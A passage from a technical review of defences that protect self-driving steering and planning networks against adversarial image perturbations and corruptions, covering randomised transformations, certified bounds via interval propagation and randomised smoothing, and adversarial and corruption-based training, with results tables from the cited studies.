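Random cropping or resizing adds little variation that such a patch doesn't already tolerate. Xie and colleagues' defence varies the image size by about 10%. An object's apparent size grows by 11% as a car approaches from 10 to 9 metres, which takes one frame at 72 km/h. A patch that works throughout an approach should therefore tolerate this defence too. This is plausible, but Bouzidi and colleagues did not test defences against the patch. The argument is weaker for Guo and colleagues' crops, which enlarge the picture about 2.5 times and can cut out the patch.

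### An untuned attack on driving planners

Bouzidi and colleagues tested three defences against their digital attack, which changes each pixel of the front camera's image by at most 8 levels out of 255. They applied colour jitter (random colour changes), spatial smoothing or Gaussian noise to the images from all three cameras before passing them to the planner. The attack's success rate stayed at 100% for all four planners with every defence. The table shows how far the driving score, which combines safety, progress and comfort, fell below its value on clean images.

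| Planner | No defence | Colour jitter | Smoothing | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 57.8% | 45.9% | 33.0% | 41.2% |
| GTRS-DP | 73.8% | 71.2% | 72.7% | 65.4% |
| GTRS-Aug | 65.1% | 60.3% | 62.8% | 61.4% |
| GTRS-Dense | 46.6% | 47.5% | 46.0% | 50.9% |

The attack was apparently not tuned to the defences. The study describes applying them to images that already contained the perturbation, and it used random transformations only when training the physical patches. This makes the defences' failure stronger evidence against them, because an attacker who knew about them could use the same perturbation or find a better one.

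The 100% success rate overstates the attack's strength, however, because an attack counted as successful if it lowered the driving score at all. By this measure, even the random-texture patch succeeded every time against GTRS-Aug in one recording, where the score fell by just 0.01%. Bouzidi and colleagues also give no scores for clean images with a defence, so the defence itself may have caused part of the drop. The size of the drop is more informative than the success rate. Smoothing reversed over two-fifths of the drop in DiffusionDrive's score and reduced its collision rate from 44% to 27%, while the three GTRS planners recovered little or nothing.

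These planners also differ from a steering-angle regression model because they score a fixed set of candidate paths and choose the best. The set contains between 20 and 16,384 paths, depending on the planner, although DiffusionDrive first refines its candidates. A small perturbation can switch the choice to a very different path, but one too weak to change the ranking may have no effect. The results show that simple filters can fail to protect a driving model, but not how much steering-angle error would remain after filtering.

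### The case for using them anyway

Defences of this kind make attacks take more computation. NVIDIA reports that running all the attacks on BaRT took almost a year of computing time on its DGX machines, and compares this with cryptography, which aims to make an attack require too much computation to attempt. Sitawarin and colleagues' attack kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, whereas ten are usually enough against a model without randomness.

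Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reject this as a measure of robustness, arguing that a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Their objection is strongest when the attacker can prepare in advance. Time matters more in a moving car, where an attacker who wants a new perturbation for each frame has only a fraction of a second. But Bouzidi and colleagues needed one to two seconds per image even without a defence. They also tested a single perturbation, prepared in advance and added to every frame, for which an attacker has to spend the extra time only once. It lowered GTRS-DP's score by 75.6%, slightly more than a separate perturbation for each frame did.

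BaRT also adds a few hundred milliseconds per image, several times the 50 milliseconds between updates in a car that adjusts its steering 20 times a second. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), BaRT's transformations include swirling and zooming, which would move the road in the image.

The case for these defences is stronger against attackers who don't know the defence or cannot see inside the model. Guo and colleagues' best defence stopped 90% of strong black-box attacks, and randomisation greatly reduced the close-range distance error in openpilot when the attack did not account for it. BaRT might also do well against such attackers, but *Beware the Black-Box* notes that BaRT's inventors ran no black-box tests.

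For driving models, the extra benefit may be small because transferred attacks are often weak. Deng and colleagues found that attacks transferred between steering models had an average success rate of 4%. Bouzidi and colleagues found almost no transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, though a perturbation made for GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's score from 0.86 to 0.78.

An attacker with full access to the model but no knowledge of the defence is less plausible. The car has to run both, so someone who extracts the model from the car's software can probably extract the defence too.

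## What can be guaranteed about the angle when the image changes within limits?

A defence that withstands today's attacks may still fail against a better one, as several of the defences above did. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no change to the image within a stated set can do more than a certain amount of damage. The proof holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the model, as long as the attacker's changes stay within the set.

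A classifier's certificate guarantees that the label stays the same for any change to the image within a given radius. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) built an ImageNet classifier that provably gives the right label on 49% of images under any perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.5. A steering model's certificate is an interval that provably contains the output for every allowed change to the image, such as −1 to 4 degrees. This amounts to (ε, δ)-robustness with a calculated δ, but someone still has to decide whether an interval 5 degrees wide is safe.

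### Passing ranges through the network

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network's calculation with a range. The program starts with the lowest and highest value that each pixel could have, and works out layer by layer what values each neuron could take. If a layer has weights W and an offset b, and its inputs have midpoints m and half-widths r, its outputs lie in the range

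Wm + b ± |W|r

where |W| contains the weights without their minus signs. For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), the program simply applies the function to both ends of the range. The range that leaves the last layer is a certified bound on the steering angle.

This bound is always valid but often much too wide. Suppose a neuron computes 3a − 2b from two pixels a and b, which both lie between 0.49 and 0.51. The formula gives a range from 0.45 to 0.55. But if the two pixels are always equal, the true range is only 0.49 to 0.51, a fifth as wide. The method ignores such connections in every layer. If each of nine layers unnecessarily doubled the width, the final range would be 512 times too wide.

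Rotation is especially difficult. If a picture 200 pixels wide may turn by up to 2 degrees either way, the scene at its left and right edges can move over a range of 7 pixels. A pixel there might show road, lane line or grass, so it could take most brightness values. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) handle this with parameter splitting, which cuts the 4 degrees into 4,000 slices of 0.001 degrees. They calculate an output range for each slice and take the smallest interval that contains all of them. Within a slice, no pixel's range of possible brightness is wider than about one level out of 255. Their program takes 0.11 seconds per picture on a powerful graphics card.

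### Training for a narrow interval

Earlier programs for certifying rotations were too slow to use during training. Yang and colleagues' program is fast enough, and their method, Certified Geometric Training, includes the certified range in the loss. For each batch of training pictures, it picks a random rotation θ, calculates the lowest and highest possible outputs, f_low and f_high, for a slice of 0.004 degrees around it, and minimises

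L = κ (f(x_θ) − y)² + (1 − κ) · [(f_low − y)² + (f_high − y)²] / 2

Here x_θ is the rotated picture, y is the human driver's angle, and κ is a weight that falls from 1 to 0.5 during training. If the range has midpoint m and half-width h, the last part of the formula equals (m − y)² + h². Training therefore penalises a range for being centred away from the driver's angle and for being wide.

Yang and colleagues tested this on the Udacity data with DAVE-2's layers and rotations of up to 2 degrees. They compared it with ordinary training and with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. They trained all three networks on rotated pictures. To calculate the certified MAE, they averaged the distance from the human's angle to each end of the interval and took the larger of the two averages.

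| Training | MAE | Certified MAE | Certified width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Ordinary with dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| Certified | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

A width of 180 degrees means that the proof could not rule out any angle between −90 and 90 degrees. The ordinary network's true range may be much narrower, perhaps around 10 degrees, because the geometry in an earlier section predicts that a 2-degree rotation changes the steering-wheel angle by 2.5 to 6 degrees with a look-ahead of 10 metres. Yang and colleagues do not report how far the predicted angle actually moved for any of the three networks, so their table shows that certified training makes a network much easier to prove stable, but not how much more stable it is.

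Certified training also reduced the ordinary error from 6.07 to 5.36 degrees. Yang and colleagues suggest that the interval term prevents the network from fitting the training data too closely. Dropout alone reduced the error more, to 4.85 degrees, but Yang and colleagues did not test the two methods together.

Whether an average interval of 5.43 degrees is narrow enough depends on the car's speed. The angles are probably steering-wheel angles, since a car's front wheels cannot turn by 90 degrees. If the prediction lies in the middle of the interval, the output can move by 2.7 degrees either way, or 0.17 degrees at the front wheels. By the earlier formula for pure pursuit, a constant error of this size leaves the car 5 centimetres off centre with a look-ahead of 10 metres and 85 centimetres with a look-ahead of 40 metres. At 85 centimetres the car almost touches the lane line, so the average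 interval would only just be narrow enough at 72 km/h. Some pictures will have wider intervals, and the network's ordinary error adds to the error calculated here.

The certificate also limits the harm a rotation defence could do. If the defence rotates each image by a random angle of up to 2 degrees, the predicted steering angle always stays within the certified interval. The proof assumes that rotation leaves the corners black, so it suits a defence that does the same. It applies less well to a camera that physically tilts, because new parts of the scene then appear in the corners.

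### Which changes should leave the angle alone

The loss uses the same human angle y for every rotation. This is reasonable for a small roll, which should hardly affect the steering.

The same loss would be wrong for sideways shifts. Yang and colleagues also certified classifiers of handwritten digits, and proved for 89.8% of the test images that the classifier gives the right label under any shift of up to 2 pixels in each direction. The label should stay the same there, because a shifted 7 is still a 7. But when a road picture shifts by 10 pixels, a steering network should change the steering-wheel angle by about 30 degrees, as in the earlier example, so a good network's output has to span about 60 degrees over shifts of up to 10 pixels either way. A certified width of 5 degrees over that range would prove that the network could not steer the car back after it turned slightly off course.

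An engineer could instead certify that the steering angle changes by the right amount. If c(θ) is the steering change that a shift θ requires, the training target becomes y + c(θ), and the certificate has to bound f(x_θ) − c(θ). Parameter splitting makes this easy, because c hardly varies within a slice. Yang and colleagues did not try this, but they used slices of 0.05 pixels for images of digits. At 3 degrees of steering per pixel, such a slice would add only 0.15 degrees to the width of the certified interval.

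### Smoothing with the mean

Interval bound propagation uses the network's weights and gives useful bounds only if the network was trained for it. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy and combines the outputs, much as a random-crop defence does with its crops. The guarantee applies to the combined output, so the car has to steer by that output.

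Cohen and colleagues' classifier takes a majority vote among the noisy copies. For regression, the simplest substitute is the mean,

g(x) = E[f(x + e)]

where e is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ in every pixel value. If the network's output always lies between l and u, no perturbation with an L2 distance of up to R can move the mean outside the range

l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) ± R/σ), with p = (g(x) − l)/(u − l)

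Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula uses the mean and the limits l and u, but not how much the outputs vary. Suppose steering runs from −1 to 1, the mean is 0 and R equals σ. The certified interval is then −0.68 to 0.68, or 17 degrees either way on the assumed scale of 25 degrees, even if the model outputs exactly 0 for every noisy copy. The interval is widest when the mean is 0, so the guarantee is weakest when the car drives straight ahead. For a mean of 0.9, a sharp turn, the interval is 0.48 to 0.99.

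If the output has no limits, the formula gives no guarantee, because a single extreme output can shift the mean by any amount. Steering angles have limits, but a few extreme outputs can still bias the mean. If the model outputs 0 for 95 noisy copies and 1 for five, the mean is 0.05, or 1.25 degrees, while the median is 0.

### What the median guarantees

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, therefore replaced the mean with the median. Their proof turns a question about a number into a question about a share. Choose any threshold t and let q(x) be the share of noisy copies of x for which the output is at most t. This share always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the range of the outputs. A known result about Gaussian noise then limits how fast it can change:

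Φ⁻¹(q(x + δ)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(q(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ

Suppose the attacker's perturbation δ is no larger than the noise level, so ‖δ‖ ≤ σ. Let t be the 84th percentile of the outputs on the clean picture (more exactly the 84.13th, because Φ⁻¹(0.8413) = 1). On the attacked picture, Φ⁻¹(q) is then at least 1 − 1 = 0, so q is at least 0.5. At least half of the noisy copies of the attacked picture therefore give an output of t or less, so their median cannot be above t. Similarly, the median cannot be below the 16th percentile of the outputs on the clean picture.

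For example, if the model's outputs on noisy copies of a frame have a median of 2 degrees, a 16th percentile of 0.5 and an 84th percentile of 3.5, no attack of size σ or less can move the median outside the range of 0.5 to 3.5 degrees. For a general radius R, the limits are the percentiles Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ). These are the 31st and 69th percentiles when R = σ/2, and the 2nd and 98th when R = 2σ.

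Unlike the bound for the mean, this interval is narrow whenever the noisy outputs agree. But the noise has to be far larger than the attack it protects against. Each of Yang and colleagues' driving pictures has 39,600 values (66 × 200 pixels in three colours). With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the noise typically changes each value by 64 brightness levels out of 255. An attack with a total size of 0.25, spread evenly, changes each value by a third of a level. A driving network may not steer consistently under such heavy noise. In Priyadershi and Frtunikj's test of filters, noise of 70 levels typically moved Alpamayo's waypoints by about 3 metres.

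Chiang and colleagues tested the method on object detectors, treating the corners of each box as numbers to predict. They used σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.36 and 2,000 noisy copies per picture. With a denoiser in front of the detector, YOLOv3's score on ordinary pictures fell from 48.7% to about 32%, and its guaranteed score under attack was 4.2%. Without the denoiser, the two scores were 9.5% and 0.4%. The proof allows any processing after the noise is added, so a filter that is a poor defence by itself can still strengthen the guarantee.

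An attack on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects it found by only 1.1%, and Chiang and colleagues concluded that their bound was probably quite loose. But the attack used only five noisy copies to estimate each gradient, and Sitawarin and colleagues' later work on random defences suggests that a more thorough attack might have done more damage.

The program also has to estimate the percentiles from a limited number of runs. With 2,000 outputs sorted from smallest to largest, the 84th percentile should be close to the 1,683rd. For 99.999% confidence that the estimate isn't too low, the program has to use roughly the 1,752nd, which widens the interval a little. With only 20 runs, even the largest output has just a 97% chance of exceeding the true 84th percentile.

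At 20 frames per second, 2,000 runs per frame requires 40,000 runs per second. A small network like DAVE-2 might reach this rate on a good graphics card, but a planner with 10 billion parameters could not. Certified Geometric Training adds no computation at run time, because its guarantee applies to the plain network.

### Choosing the tolerance first

Median smoothing starts with the size of the attack and calculates an interval. Later methods let the engineer choose the acceptable error and then calculate how large an attack the model can withstand. Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, ask that the output stay within the tolerance with at least a chosen probability P. If a share p of the noisy outputs is acceptable on the clean picture, a single noisy run meets this condition up to a radius of

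R = σ (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P))

If 99% of the noisy outputs for a frame lie within 2 degrees of the desired angle, the output stays within 2 degrees with at least 90% probability under any attack of size up to 1.04σ.

A 10% failure rate per frame is far too high for a car. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) lowers this rate with a trimmed mean. The method sorts the outputs of n noisy runs, discards a share α from each end and averages the rest. With α = 0 this is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median.

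If at most αn outputs lie outside the tolerance, trimming removes all of them, and the average of the rest must be acceptable. When each of 50 runs has a 90% probability of being acceptable, trimming 10 outputs from each end gives an acceptable result with 99% probability. In the example above, the same radius of 1.04σ would then have a 99% guarantee. Without trimming, all 50 outputs would have to be acceptable, and the probability of that is 0.5%. Rekavandi and colleagues allow outliers of any size, so the 0.5% figure is too pessimistic for a steering model, whose outputs are limited.

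They also show that when P is 50%, their certificate's radius is the same as that of a classifier with two classes, "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

Zhang and Frank argue that sorting outputs into acceptable and unacceptable discards useful information. Their certificate applies to the ordinary mean and uses the variance C of the noisy outputs. By the variance alone, an attack of size R can move the mean by at most

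√C · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1)

If the noisy outputs have a standard deviation of 3 degrees and R equals σ, the limit is 3.9 degrees. This works without any limits on the output, and it rewards a network whose outputs agree. Zhang and Frank then add the gradient G of the smoothed output, which measures how steeply it changes with the picture:

√(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R · G

In the same example, the limit falls to 2.5 degrees if the gradient is zero, because the output then changes only slowly at first. A tighter version of the limit also uses the output's mean and natural range, and the paper gives steering angles as an example of an output with such a range.

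The paper did not test a steering model. Its main test used a network that predicts how far a handwritten digit has been rotated, with a tolerance of 10 degrees. The tightest version certified an average radius of 0.210, compared with 0.120 for α-smoothing. At a radius of 0.15, it certified 95% of the images with a correct prediction, compared with 39% for α-smoothing. The paper gives the radius in "pixels", but it measures changes in brightness, not movement. Spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, a change of 0.210 is about two brightness levels out of 255 per pixel.

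A tolerance of 10 degrees would also be much too loose for steering at speed. With a look-ahead of 40 metres, a constant error of 10 degrees at the steering wheel leaves the car 3.1 metres off centre. A tighter tolerance would shrink the certified radius.

Zhang and Frank compared their certificates with real attacks on 100 digits. In the 82 cases where they could measure how large an attack had to be to succeed, that size was on average 3.4 times the certified radius. In two of these cases, the attack succeeded inside the certified radius. The formulas hold exactly for the true variance and gradient, but the program estimates both from samples, and the method's confidence limits are only approximate. Such a certificate is therefore a statistical guarantee, unlike an interval from bound propagation, which holds without exception.

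### Certificates for predicted paths

Researchers have applied smoothing to driving mainly in trajectory prediction, which forecasts where pedestrians or other vehicles will go. The input is a short list of past positions instead of an image, so the noise corrupts far fewer values.

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, certified three networks that predict the next 4.8 seconds of a pedestrian's path from the last nine positions. They allowed errors in the past positions with a total size of up to 0.1 metres. The median gave much narrower bounds than the mean, which they could use only after clipping every prediction to the range that occurred on the training data.

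Smoothing the EqMotion network raised its average error at the final position only from 1.12 to 1.14 metres. The certified error, measured to the farthest point within the bounds, was 2.07 metres. A denoiser again helped, narrowing the bounds from 1.20 to 0.78 metres either side of the prediction at the same accuracy.

These bounds may still be too wide for driving. Bahari and colleagues found that another pedestrian's true path came too close to smoothed EqMotion's prediction in 10.6% of cases. The figure rose to 57% when they counted every case in which another pedestrian was within the certified bounds. A car that treated the bounds as occupied space would therefore register a possible collision in more than half of the scenes. Adding more noise would narrow the bounds, but with extreme noise the smoothed network would give the same prediction for every input.

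Each prediction used 100 noisy copies and took less than 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card. That is fast enough for forecasting pedestrians' movements, but 0.1 seconds is twice the interval between steering commands sent 20 times per second.

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well smoothing works on predictions of other vehicles' paths, but did not calculate certificates. The smoothing averaged over only 20 noisy copies, with noise added either to the vehicle's past positions or to its past control inputs, such as acceleration. The attack altered the vehicle's past path by up to a set distance. The table gives each network's average displacement error in metres with whichever kind of noise worked better for that network, at the lowest noise level and without retraining.

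| Network and scene | Smoothing | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | none | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | positions | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| Trajectron++, left turns | none | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.06 |
| Trajectron++, left turns | positions | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.02 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | none | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
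| ADAPT, roundabouts | controls | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| ADAPT, left turns | none | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.95 |
| ADAPT, left turns | controls | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.43 |

Smoothing reduced the error under attack in every row, though only negligibly for Trajectron++ on left turns. Without an attack, it nearly tripled Trajectron++'s error on roundabouts, which does not fit the paper's summary that smoothing preserves accuracy in that case. Schumann and colleagues leave open whether certificates for these predictions would be tight enough to be useful.

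### Brightness changes and moved pixels

Smoothing with pixel noise protects against small changes in brightness but guarantees almost nothing about geometric transformations. Suppose a distant lane line covers 12 pixels and is brighter than the road by 30% of the full range. Moving it sideways by one pixel changes 24 pixels in three colour channels, which is an L2 distance of 2.5. That is five times the radius for which Cohen and colleagues certified their classifier, even without counting changes in the rest of the picture. A certificate for rotation can cover such large changes because it considers only the pictures that a rotation can produce.

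Most attacks on driving models limit the change to each pixel value, often to 8 levels out of 255, whereas smoothing limits the total L2 distance. Dividing an L2 radius by the square root of the number of values, about 199 for Yang and colleagues' pictures, gives the guaranteed limit per value. A radius of 0.5 therefore only covers changes of up to 0.6 levels per value.

Smoothing could also use random rotations instead of pixel noise. If the rotation angle had a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the median argument would suggest that a further rotation of up to 2 degrees keeps the median steering angle between the 16th and 84th percentiles. Two successive rotations do not give exactly the same picture as one larger rotation, because each estimates values between pixels, so a proof would have to allow for the difference. Yang and colleagues mention such certificates for classifiers, and each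 certificate can need up to 10,000 runs per picture.

A rotation defence under attack would need both kinds of guarantee at once, because the attacker changes the pixels before the defence rotates them. Interval bound propagation can handle this in principle by widening every pixel's range before the rotation. But an attack that can shift each pixel by up to 8 levels in either direction makes each range 16 levels wide, compared with at most about one level in Yang and colleagues' Udacity test, so the certified steering interval would probably be far wider than 5.43 degrees.

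## Which training methods make the steering output more stable?

An engineer can also train the network on altered images until its steering output changes less in response to the alterations, rather than transforming the camera image. This takes extra work during training, but usually little or none while the car is driving. It depends on giving each altered image the correct steering label.

Training images altered by noise, blur, fog or an attacker's perturbation can keep their original steering label, but shifted views need a corrected one, as in the training of ALVINN and DAVE-2. A run-time defence that shifts images creates a conflict, because the network should ignore a shift made by the defence but steer in response to the same shift when the car has moved. Training on both kinds of example would push the network towards an average of the two answers, unless something else in the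 image, such as a black border, shows that the defence made the shift. Blurring and denoising do not cause this conflict.

### Retraining on attacked images

In its full form, adversarial training solves

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights and L is the loss, such as the squared steering error. The inner part is an attack, which looks for the perturbation δ, no larger than ε, that causes the largest error on each training image. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The two alternate throughout training, so the network always faces attacks on its current weights. With a ten-step attack, each update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

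Deng and colleagues tested a much shorter version. They added attacked images to the training data and retrained each of their three models, using one of their five attacks at a time. The table shows how often the gradient sign attack succeeded before and after retraining, and the RMSE on clean images.

| Model | No retraining | Retrained on gradient sign images | Retrained on AdvGAN images | Clean RMSE before | Clean RMSE after, all five versions |
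|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 59.2% | 39.3% | 52.2% | 0.096 | 0.089 to 0.103 |
| DAVE-2 copy | 31.8% | 12.0% | 15.0% | 0.106 | 0.112 to 0.116 |
| VGG16 | 16.2% | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.091 | 0.079 to 0.092 |

The gradient sign attack was the weakest of the five, and retraining did little against the others. Their success rates stayed above 90%, except for the universal AdvGAN attack on the DAVE-2 copy, whose rate fell from 96.4% to 89.5%. Deng and colleagues conclude that retraining also helps to some extent against the optimisation attack, but that attack became more successful against 10 of the 15 retrained models.

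VGG16 resisted the gradient sign attack best after training on AdvGAN images, even better than after training on images from the gradient sign attack. This suggests that retraining made the models slightly less sensitive in general rather than making them resistant to one attack. Retraining another copy on random noise would have tested this.

The results are good evidence that one round of retraining does not protect a steering model from strong attacks, but they provide little evidence about the full method, which generates new attacks throughout training. Retraining removes some of a model's weak points and creates new ones, which the old attacked images do not cover. The test was also harsh, because AdvGAN could change each pixel value by up to 77 levels out of 255, far more than the usual 8. And with a threshold of 0.3, retraining that halved a shift from 0.7 to 0.35 would have shown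 no benefit.

Deng and colleagues also tried defensive distillation. Normally, a second classifier learns from the first one's class probabilities, which contain more information than a single label. A steering model has no class probabilities, so they trained the second network to match both the first one's steering output and the activity of its last fully connected layer. At one setting, this reduced the gradient sign attack's success on Epoch from about 60% to near 10%, a much larger drop than retraining achieved. It also weakened the optimisation attack but not the other three. Their explanation is that distillation smooths the network's gradients, which does little to stop AdvGAN from exploiting features such as lane lines.

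### Retraining openpilot's distance model

Chen and colleagues retrained openpilot's Supercombo network on 9,600 video frames altered by either a single attack or an equal mix of four. The table gives the average signed error in the predicted distance to the car ahead, in metres.

| Training frames | Auto-PGD, 0–20 m | Auto-PGD, 60–80 m | Random noise, 0–20 m | Random noise, 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
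| No retraining | 34.45 | 8.49 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Random noise | 7.43 | 7.01 | not tested | not tested |
| Gradient sign | 16.83 | 3.97 | −0.06 | −0.20 |
| CAP-Attack | 7.78 | 5.10 | 0.18 | −1.43 |
| Mix of all four | 5.84 | 1.47 | 0.25 | −43.04 |

At close range, the mix works about as well against Auto-PGD as the randomisation and DiffPIR defences, which left errors of about 5 metres. It does better than either at long range and adds no processing time.

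Training on random noise alone achieved most of the close-range improvement, although noise takes almost no effort to generate and barely affected the original model. The test may have been easy, because Chen and colleagues apparently computed the attacked frames once, on the original network, and drew both training and test frames from them. Any retraining that changes the network enough can make perturbations fitted to the old weights less effective. An attacker who computed new perturbations for the retrained network would probably cause larger errors.

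The error of −43.04 metres would make a car 70 metres ahead seem only 27 metres away. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training improved robustness nearby but reduced it at longer distances. Their other results do not fit this explanation well. At the same range, the same network's average error was between 0.16 and 1.47 metres under the three deliberate attacks, which are stronger than random noise. Its training had also included random noise, and between 40 and 60 metres its error under noise was only −0.02 metres. The −43.04 figure could come from a few unusual frames or a mistake in the table, and the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone treats the result as a general drawback of adversarial training.

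Training on only one attack can make a model more vulnerable to another, at least in one stop-sign detector. Training it on RP2's printable perturbations lowered its detection score under the gradient sign attack from 72.7% to 40.8%.

### Choosing the most harmful corruptions

Bad weather, poor light and faulty cameras degrade images without any attacker. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2021; a different group from the inventors of APE-GAN) adapts adversarial training to such corruptions. It uses nine basic ones: blur, noise, lens distortion, and separate changes to red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness.

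The researchers apply each corruption at several strengths and compare them using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ statistically inside a pretrained image classifier. They space the strengths more closely where steering accuracy falls quickly. In each round of training, they test the network on every strength, pick the most harmful one for each corruption, and train on those nine sets and the clean images. The method is "gradient-free" because it finds the worst case by testing each strength, so it also works for corruptions whose gradients are hard to calculate. A final stage trains on clean images alone and stops if accuracy on the corrupted ones starts to fall.

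Shen and colleagues score the network by mean accuracy. They measure the share of predictions within 1.5, 3, 7.5, 15, 30 and 75 (apparently degrees) of the human's steering angle, then average the six shares. A prediction that is 2 degrees off scores 83%, and one that is 20 degrees off scores 33%. The table shows the average improvement in this score, in per cent, over a DAVE-2-type network trained only on clean images from SullyChen, a set of recorded drives. "Unseen" corruptions, such as snow, fog and JPEG compression, did not occur in training.

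| Training | Clean | Single corruption | Combined corruptions | Unseen corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corrupted images added at once | −0.4 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| AdvBN, a gradient-based adversarial method | −0.7 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Most harmful strengths | 0.9 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 9.1 |
| Most harmful strengths, plus a branch that analyses image frequencies | 2.1 | 23.9 | 22.1 | 13.8 |

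Choosing the harmful corruption strengths made little difference for single corruptions but helped with combined ones. Much of the remaining advantage came from the extra branch, which changes the network as well as its training. The paper's "up to 97%" improvement comes from its best test case, and the average improvements are much lower.

The effect on clean images varied by network and dataset. With the DAVE-2-type network, the score rose on data from SullyChen, Audi, Waymo and a small Honda set, but fell by 2.6% on a larger Honda set. The score of the very deep ResNet152 also fell by about 1% on the small Honda set.

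Changes in colour and brightness harmed steering more than blur, noise or lens distortion with a similar Fréchet distance. Lens distortion is the only geometric change of these. It moves pixels towards or away from the centre of the image, so a road that meets the horizon at the centre still meets it there, and it is reasonable to keep the original steering label. But there is no reason to expect that training on lens distortion prepares a network for images shifted sideways.

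### Learning to steer and denoise together

Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2022), in *AutoJoin*, use the same corruptions but add a second task to the training. They split the steering network into an encoder, which turns the image into a compact set of features, and a head, which turns those features into an angle. During training, they attach a five-layer decoder that tries to rebuild the clean image from the same features. The combined loss is

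L = λ₁ ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ₂ |a − y|

where x is the clean image, x̂ the decoder's reconstruction, a the predicted angle and y the human's angle. On three of their four data sets, the steering term has ten times the weight of the reconstruction term.

Training starts with clean images. The program then raises the maximum corruption strength by a tenth of the full range each time a pass through the data improves the loss. It cycles through all the corruptions and picks a random strength for each image.

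After training, the engineer removes the decoder, and the car runs only the original steering network. This is the main difference from putting a denoiser in front of a fixed model. A run-time denoiser must output a full image, and if it erases a distant lane line, the steering model never receives that line. AutoJoin's steering head works directly from the encoder's features, and the steering term in the loss penalises the encoder for dropping information the head uses. AutoJoin also adds no computation in the car.

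Villarreal and colleagues also tried training the network to steer from its own reconstructions. When they gave this task most of the weight, the mean absolute error rose from 2.86 to 5.08 on clean SullyChen images and from 1.12 to 14.98 on Honda images. They think the reconstructions had lost information, which supports the concern about run-time denoisers.

The same change seemed to help on Waymo images, but the scores are suspicious because the error was exactly 18.00 on clean images, combined corruptions and unseen corruptions. The mean accuracy was also identical in all three. A network that gave almost the same answer for every image would produce this pattern.

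The table gives the mean absolute errors from Villarreal and colleagues' own tests, apparently in degrees at the steering wheel.

| Data and training | Clean | Single corruption | Combined corruptions | Unseen corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SullyChen, clean images only | 3.35 | 11.33 | 25.03 | 10.94 |
| SullyChen, AdvBN | 5.06 | 9.18 | 20.36 | 9.78 |
| SullyChen, Shen and colleagues | 3.08 | 3.76 | 16.27 | 6.01 |
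| SullyChen, AutoJoin without its decoder | 3.09 | 3.81 | 11.90 | 5.33 |
| SullyChen, AutoJoin | 2.86 | 3.53 | 11.21 | 5.12 |
| Honda, clean images only | 1.63 | 11.86 | 22.73 | 13.65 |
| Honda, Shen and colleagues | 0.93 | 2.52 | 13.20 | 4.94 |
| Honda, AutoJoin | 1.12 | 1.98 | 14.56 | 2.89 |

Training on corrupted images accounts for about 95% of AutoJoin's improvement on corrupted SullyChen images, and the decoder for about 5%. On clean images the gain is small, and the decoder contributes nearly half of it. An engineer could therefore get most of the benefit by training on widely varied corruptions, without adding a decoder. Changes of hue, saturation and brightness were especially useful. Leaving them out of training raised the error under combined corruptions from 11.21 to 18.05.

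AutoJoin also trains faster. One pass through the Honda data takes 131 seconds, compared with 785 seconds for the method of Shen and colleagues, which trains on the original images plus nine corrupted copies.

An average error of 11.2 degrees is still large. If the error were constant, a car using pure pursuit with a 40-metre look-ahead would settle 3.5 metres off centre. These open-loop tests do not show whether the errors are constant. However, Lambertenghi and colleagues' retrained DAVE-2 completed more of its simulated drives in fog, so this kind of training can help a moving car.

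Villarreal and colleagues also report a "superb ability" to resist gradient attacks. On Audi images, AutoJoin's mean accuracy fell from 84.7% to 81.1% under the strongest version of the gradient sign attack, while the standard network's fell from 78.0% to 50.1%. However, they computed the attacks on a network trained only on clean images, like the standard network. The attacks had to transfer to AutoJoin, which usually makes them weaker, so the test shows little about how well AutoJoin would resist an attacker with access to its weights.

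### Directing the network's attention

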